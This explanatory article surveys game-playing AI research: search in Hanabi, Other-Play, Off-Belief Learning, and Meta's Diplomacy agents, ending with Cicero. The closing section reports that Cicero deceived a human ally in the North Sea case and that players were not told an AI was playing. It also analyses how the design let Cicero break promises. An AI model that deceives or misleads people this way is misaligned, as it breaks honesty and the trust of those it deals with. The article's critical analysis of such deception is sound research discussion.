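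The best blueprint was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which Hu and Foerster had trained by reinforcement learning. Without search, it averaged 24.08 points and got a perfect score in 56.1% of two-player games. When one player used search, the average rose to 24.53 points and the share of perfect scores to 71.1%. When both did, these rose to 24.61 and 75.5%. Search also raised a hand-written program's average from 22.99 to 24.21, higher than that of any learned policy without search.

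Facebook AI (2019) announced that the bot exceeded elite human performance, based on the judgement of experienced players. The evidence was thin because no reliable statistics existed for top players. These experienced players guessed that the best might get perfect scores 60% to 70% of the time.

Later methods improved on this search. Keeping an exact list of possibilities becomes impractical in games with more hidden information, so Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, trained a network to estimate them. Fickinger and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, adjusted the policy itself during play. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) reports that this method scored 24.62 in ordinary two-player Hanabi. That is hardly an improvement, but the method gained much more in a harder version with only two hint tokens.

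All of these scores come from partners that share a policy. Lerer and colleagues stated that their search assumes perfect knowledge of the partner's policy, which is reasonable for robots from the same factory but not for unfamiliar partners.

### Other-Play

Agents that haven't trained together do very badly at Hanabi. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 SAD agents that differed only in network layout and random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with each other. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of the kind of convention that causes this, in which the hint "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card. Another agent might just as well use "red" for this.

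Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner one has never trained with. Jakob Foerster's University of Oxford profile credits him with developing the problem at Facebook. Foerster and Hu were equal lead contributors to the 2020 paper, which they wrote with Lerer and Peysakhovich.

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest average score *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play changes the partner's policy at random during training:

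π* = argmax E_φ [*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here φ is a symmetry, a way of relabelling the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffles them separately for each player at the start of every training game. One player's blue may be the other's red, so the players gain nothing by giving "blue" a secret meaning.

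A game with ten levers shows why this helps. Two strangers each choose a lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play always settles on a lever that pays 1, but separate training runs settle on different ones. Two strangers then match one time in nine and average 0.11. Under Other-Play, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers but leaves the tenth alone. If a policy picks the tenth lever with probability *p*, its average score is

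0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9

because both players pick the tenth with probability *p*², and if both pick from the other nine they match one time in nine. The maximum is 0.9, at *p* = 1. Other-Play therefore chooses the one lever that self-play would never choose. If the strangers both use Other-Play, neither can gain by switching to another way of choosing a policy.

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised SAD's average score with other agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the agents additionally learned to predict whether each card was safe to play or discard. This alone raised the score to 17.65. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07, with almost no drop in score when agents played with copies of themselves.

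They also recruited 20 people from a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. This is encouraging for a small test, though an earlier hand-written program had averaged about 15 points with people. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so doing well with other machines does not guarantee doing well with people.

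Other-Play has two main limits. Someone has to supply the game's symmetries, which is easy for card colours but hard for traffic. Shuffling also removes only conventions that depend on a symmetry. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) notes that the agents also tend to use number hints to tell a partner to play. They can therefore fail with a partner that uses colour hints.

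### Off-Belief Learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) dealt with both limits by controlling what an agent may conclude from its partner's behaviour. The method starts from a policy π₀ that acts at random, and trains a new policy π₁ to choose the best action assuming that π₀ made every past move and π₁ will make every future one. If the partner hints "green", the agent learns only that the card is green, because a random player's hint has no hidden meaning. The agent still gives useful hints because it expects sensible play from now on.

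"Off-Belief Learning" illustrates this with a game between Alice, who sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, who guesses. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light at no penalty, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Self-play agents used the light as a code, but agents from half of the training runs used the opposite code from the rest, so pairs from different runs scored either 10 or −10. Agents trained with off-belief learning give the light no meaning. Alice instead gives up 5 points to show Bob the pet, and they score 5 every time, even when they come from different runs.

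Repeating the method with π₁ in place of the random policy trains a second level, and further repetitions train higher ones. At each level, the agent can infer a little more from its partner's moves, for instance that a partner who avoids an apparently good move probably has a reason. In theory each level has only one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy without anyone specifying the game's symmetries.

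The results in two-player Hanabi fit this well. Color Bot is an agent trained to favour colour hints, and Clone Bot imitates human games from a website.

| Agent | With itself | With another training run | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
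| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level 1 result shows that a team can score nearly 21 points without conventions. By level 4, the agent played about as well as Other-Play when each was paired with a copy of itself, and better with unfamiliar partners. Other-Play did better only with a partner that used number hints, but Other-Play had also produced that partner.

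The Clone Bot scores suggest that Off-Belief Learning would also do better with real people, but Hu and colleagues did not test this. The Color Bot scores may be hard to reproduce, because *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* reports that training a colour-hinting partner gave inconsistent results from run to run.

Off-Belief Learning guarantees a single solution only when players take turns. Researchers can put simultaneous moves in an artificial order, but the order they choose may change the policy. The agent also cannot adapt to its partner during a game, as people often do. Hu and colleagues thought such adaptation would need fundamentally new methods.

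Other researchers tried giving agents more varied experience. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) used games played by several policies to train a network to infer hidden cards, then tested it on policies it had not seen. Zero-shot coordination was still a research topic in 2026, when Foerster's laboratory advertised a position that included it, according to AcademicJobs' *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Machine Learning*.

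### Where Peysakhovich and Foerster went

Peysakhovich, who had moved to Sutter Hill Ventures by October 2023, wrote a 2024 preprint with William Berman on image generation, according to his dblp page.

Foerster joined Oxford's engineering department in autumn 2021, according to the University of Oxford's staff page *Jakob Foerster*, and leads a laboratory there. Foerster's website, *Jakob N. Foerster*, also listed a position at FAIR as of September 2025. By September 2026 Foerster was one of five leaders of the British Open-ended Learning & Discovery Lab, a new publicly funded AI laboratory shared by Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. The lab was recruiting up to 12 postdoctoral fellows, according to ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026).

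## The Diplomacy agents and Cicero

Diplomacy combines the two problems that Lerer had studied with Peysakhovich, because allies may cheat or have habits that an agent never encountered in training. Lerer worked on the game mainly with Noam Brown. Between 2020 and 2022, they and Anton Bakhtin, another FAIR researcher, published four agents with various colleagues. The first agent used a search method from poker.

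### Learning from regret

Lerer and Brown were equal first authors of *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), which improved on the standard way of computing poker strategies. In the standard method, a program plays against itself over and over and keeps a regret *R* for each action, a running total of how much more it would have earned by choosing that action. It then picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

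π(*a*) = max(0, *R*(*a*)) / Σ max(0, *R*(*b*))

where the sum covers every available action *b*. If raising has a regret of 3, calling 1 and folding −2, the program raises three times in four, calls once in four and never folds. The results change the regrets, and the program repeats the process. In a two-player game with opposed interests, the average of all these policies approaches an equilibrium.

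A large poker game has too many situations to store regrets for each one in a table. Earlier programs usually merged similar hands to shrink the table, which required deciding in advance which hands counted as similar. Lerer, Brown and their co-authors instead trained a neural network to estimate the regrets, so that what it learned from one hand could apply to similar hands.

### The rules that matter

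Each of Diplomacy's seven players controls a European power. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and wins by holding 18 centres. On every turn the players negotiate non-binding agreements privately in pairs, then write down their orders and reveal them all at once.

A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army over water or support another unit. A supported attack beats an unsupported defender, and players can support each other's units, so a player with four units needs allies. In no-press Diplomacy the players cannot talk, and supporting another player's unit is one of the few ways to show goodwill.

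Many games end in a draw. A common scoring rule then squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum of all the players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven players' scores always add to 100%, so the average score is 14.3%.

The number of possible moves makes any search difficult. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with ten units has about 140 trillion possible combinations.

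### SearchBot

Jonathan Gray, Lerer and colleagues made the search manageable in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) by starting from human play. Gray and Lerer were equal first authors. The team trained a network on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. The resulting policy, called the blueprint, predicts what a fairly good human would do.

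SearchBot, the finished agent, considers only the moves that the blueprint rates most likely, usually five for each unit a player has. It tries combinations of the seven players' moves, simulates two or three more rounds of movement with everyone following the blueprint, and uses a second network to estimate the final scores. Regret matching, the rule in the formula above, turns these estimates into a policy for every player. The computation took 2 to 20 minutes a turn.

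Search raised the average score against six copies of DipNet, an older imitation agent, from 20.2% for the blueprint alone to 51.1% for SearchBot. In 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, SearchBot averaged 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players.

Regret matching is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with seven players, and even if it did, two agents might compute different ones. Gray and colleagues checked this by averaging the policies from independent runs, and found that the average was about as close to an equilibrium as a single run. The shared blueprint probably helped, since it fixed both the candidate moves and all the play that followed.

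They also invited the top two finishers in the 2017 world championship to look for weaknesses. In 35 games against six copies of each bot, the experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and only 5.7% against SearchBot, even though they played SearchBot last and had the most practice by then. SearchBot was too slow to train an opponent against, so Gray and colleagues trained one against a fast imitation of it. That opponent scored at least 42% against the imitation. The real SearchBot is almost certainly harder to beat, but nobody measured by how much.

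### Learning from scratch, and why it failed

Chess and Go programs had become superhuman without training on human games, and in 2021 Bakhtin, David Wu, Lerer and Brown tried the same approach with Diplomacy. Their agent, DORA, started with randomly initialized networks. On each turn of self-play it computed an equilibrium among plausible moves, then trained one network to propose those moves and another to predict the resulting scores.

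DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game it did very well with copies of itself but badly with anyone else, because it had learned conventions that no human shared. Self-play agents in Hanabi had the same problem. Starting the training from human games helped only a little, because self-play gradually moved the agent away from how humans play.

### Staying close to human play

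The solution was to penalise the agent for straying from human play throughout, both in training and in search. The method is called piKL, and Athul Paul Jacob, Wu, Lerer and others published it in 2022. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also stays near an anchor policy τ, which a network learns from human games. The player maximises

average score − λ × *D*(π, τ)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

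π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average value of action *a* given what the other players are likely to do, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, but the first is worth 0.3 and the second 0.5. When λ is 1, the two results are 0.8 × e^0.3 ≈ 1.08 and 0.2 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.33, which scale to probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23, so the player still mostly does what people do. When λ is 0.1, they are 0.8 × e³ ≈ 16.1 and 0.2 × e⁵ ≈ 29.7, or about 0.35 and 0.65, so the better move becomes the more likely choice. A move that people never make has an anchor probability of zero and stays at zero however much it is worth.

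The value of each player's move depends on everyone else's policy, so the program has to repeat the calculation many times until the policies settle. The resulting policies predicted human moves at least as well as plain imitation and played far better. This makes sense because an imitation model also copies blunders that a real player in that position would probably have noticed.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single λ with a range. People vary in how much they play by habit or calculate, so the agent, Diplodocus, models each player's λ as anything from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the opening turn, it chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001, so human habits barely constrain them, but it still accounts for those habits in other players. The paper credits Lerer, one of six equal first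 authors, mainly with infrastructure, direction and this method.

The test was a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one bot, and the humans knew that a bot was playing but not which player. The organisers entered DORA, two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, which plays the best response to a model that only imitates humans. The ranks below cover the 43 people and bots that played at least five games, and are based on Elo rating, which accounts for the strength of opponents. The margins are one standard error.

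| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Top-ranked human | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, or even than BRBot. In games among bots, which could be run in much larger numbers, both versions of Diplodocus scored 28% or 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Three experts reviewed the tournament games without knowing which bot was which, and all chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like as an ally. DORA's poor result is the clearest in the table and is good evidence that an agent needs human data in this game.

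### How Cicero turns plans into messages

Cicero, the last of the four agents, had to talk with the other players as well as choose moves. Communications of the ACM describes the problem as circular, because what a player should do depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they expect of that player, and talk changes all of it. In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin, Brown, Lerer and their colleagues dealt with this problem by separating planning from language. A planner based on piKL decides on moves, and a language model writes messages that fit them.

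Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2022. The team trained it on text from the internet and then on webDiplomacy games, 40,408 of which included conversation, about 12.9 million messages in all. Training of this kind produces plausible Diplomacy chat without a purpose, so the team gave the model an extra input called the intent, a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's help, the model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

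Human players do not label their messages with intents, so the team trained a network to infer them. The network learned to predict moves from conversation, using only games in which another program had found no sign of lying. It then labelled every message with the moves one would expect if the conversation had stopped there and both sides had agreed. The team did not use the moves players went on to make as labels, because players lie and change their minds. A false promise of support, for example, was labelled "support" even though the support never came. The language model learned from these examples to write messages that match their intents. On a small test set, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time.

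During a game, the planner supplies the intent. Its anchor policy takes the conversation into account, so a promise from England raises the planner's estimate of how likely England is to do as promised. But the estimate also depends on whether England would gain by breaking the promise. *CICERO* (2022), Meta's announcement, shows why imitation alone is not enough. A player could write that he is glad Cicero agreed to leave Paris. In human games such a message nearly always follows a real agreement, so a pure imitator might leave Paris even though it had agreed to nothing.

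For its own part of the intent, Cicero uses the move it currently plans to make. For the recipient's part, it picks whichever of the recipient's plausible moves is best for Cicero. It recalculates both every time it sends or receives a message.

Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They judged 87% consistent with the board and 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 62% and 76% for a language model that saw neither the board nor the plan. Before sending a message, Cicero runs it through several filters:

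- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. The team had trained them to tell human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones, and in a test they caught 83% of the nonsense.
- Another filter rejects messages that make the intended moves seem less likely. It caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent, at the price of discarding 24% of all messages.
- A value filter predicts how the other players would respond to a message and rejects it if the response would hurt Cicero. Experts preferred the messages it accepted to those it rejected 62% of the time.

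### Forty games against 82 people

Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

Meta advertised the result as more than double the average human score. This is true but flattering, because the scores in a game add up to 100%, so a high score for Cicero lowers the average of the other players. If Cicero scores 25.8%, the other six average (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4%. Cicero scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would get in its place. That is still a strong result, and about as good as those of SearchBot and Diplodocus, which played without conversation, although the opponents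 were different.

The league also suited Cicero. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and the team suspected that this time pressure made Cicero's mistakes less noticeable. Longer, more detailed negotiations would give it more chances to contradict itself. The "top 10%" includes people who had played only two games, whose averages depend heavily on luck.

It is less clear how much the conversation contributed. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist who studies negotiating agents, called the work "impressive" in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), but doubted that the dialogue mattered as much as the planning. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between people and Cicero. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but was weak at persuasion and deception, which suggests that it won mainly by choosing better moves.

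DipLLM, a large language model that researchers fine-tuned in 2025 for no-press Diplomacy, the version without negotiation, picks orders one unit at a time so it doesn't have to choose among trillions of combinations. It beat Cicero's no-press play with about 1.5% as much training data. The comparison doesn't cover Cicero's ability to negotiate.

### Lerer's part, and the argument about honesty

The Cicero paper lists its authors alphabetically, but its notes mark Lerer as one of the equal main contributors. They also credit him with helping to develop the algorithms, code and experiments and to write the paper. These credits, his role as a corresponding author and his earlier work on piKL put him near the centre of the project.

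Lerer also appears to have promoted Cicero in public. Meta published a series of videos in which "Andrew and Adam" discuss how Cicero forms alliances and uses honesty, the latter in a clip titled "Using honesty as a tactic". Andrew is Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on the project. Adam is very probably Lerer, since Meta describes the people playing alongside Goff as its own researchers, and Lerer is the only Adam in the project's credits. In the demonstration game, Cicero suggests a better move to Adam and uses its relationships with other players to keep him in check.

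The paper Lerer co-wrote goes further, stating that the team had controlled Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, thought this sounded "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", according to Missoula Current's *AI deception*. In 2023 Park and colleagues published a survey of deception by AI systems, with Cicero as a prominent example. They define deception as "the systematic production of false beliefs in others" for some purpose other than the truth. This definition does not require a system to have beliefs or intentions, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #20* points out. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote the survey, so the centre is not neutral.

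In the survey's most damaging case, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Mike Lewis, another of the paper's corresponding authors, had implied on Twitter that Cicero could not deliberately deceive, according to *We need to talk about Cicero*.

The design explains how both sides could have a point. Cicero's messages about the current turn come from the moves it plans at that moment, so they are mostly true when it sends them. But it goes on recalculating until the turn ends, and very little holds it to its word. It finally chooses the action that maximises

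value + λ × log τ(*a*)

where λ is 0.003 and τ is the anchor policy given the conversation. If values are shares of the final score, as in the team's earlier agents, Cicero will prefer a move that the conversation made a hundred times less likely as soon as it is worth 1.4 percentage points more. The value filter can also hold back a true message, for example one that would warn a neighbour of an attack.

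Promises about later turns are even weaker, because the planner covers only the current turn. The intents for future turns come from a network that imitates people, who often break their promises in this game. A pledge to defend England if somebody attacks is one such promise, and the planner doesn't check whether Cicero would keep it. This may be how Cicero misled England in the North Sea case without any part of the system having planned a lie.

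"Largely honest" is therefore a fair description of what Cicero wrote about its next move, but not of how it treated its allies over a whole game. The study also deceived players about what Cicero was. webDiplomacy tells its users that it has taken part in AI research, but the people in these 40 games did not learn that one of their opponents was an AI until the study was over. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. Gratch wanted systems like this to tell people they are dealing with an AI and not to lie to them.

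Meta responded to the survey by saying that its models "are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", a statement that *AI Systems Are Learning to Lie* (2024) quotes from the *New York Post*. This is a reason not to expect Cicero itself to deceive anyone outside the game, but it does not answer the charge about its conduct within the game.
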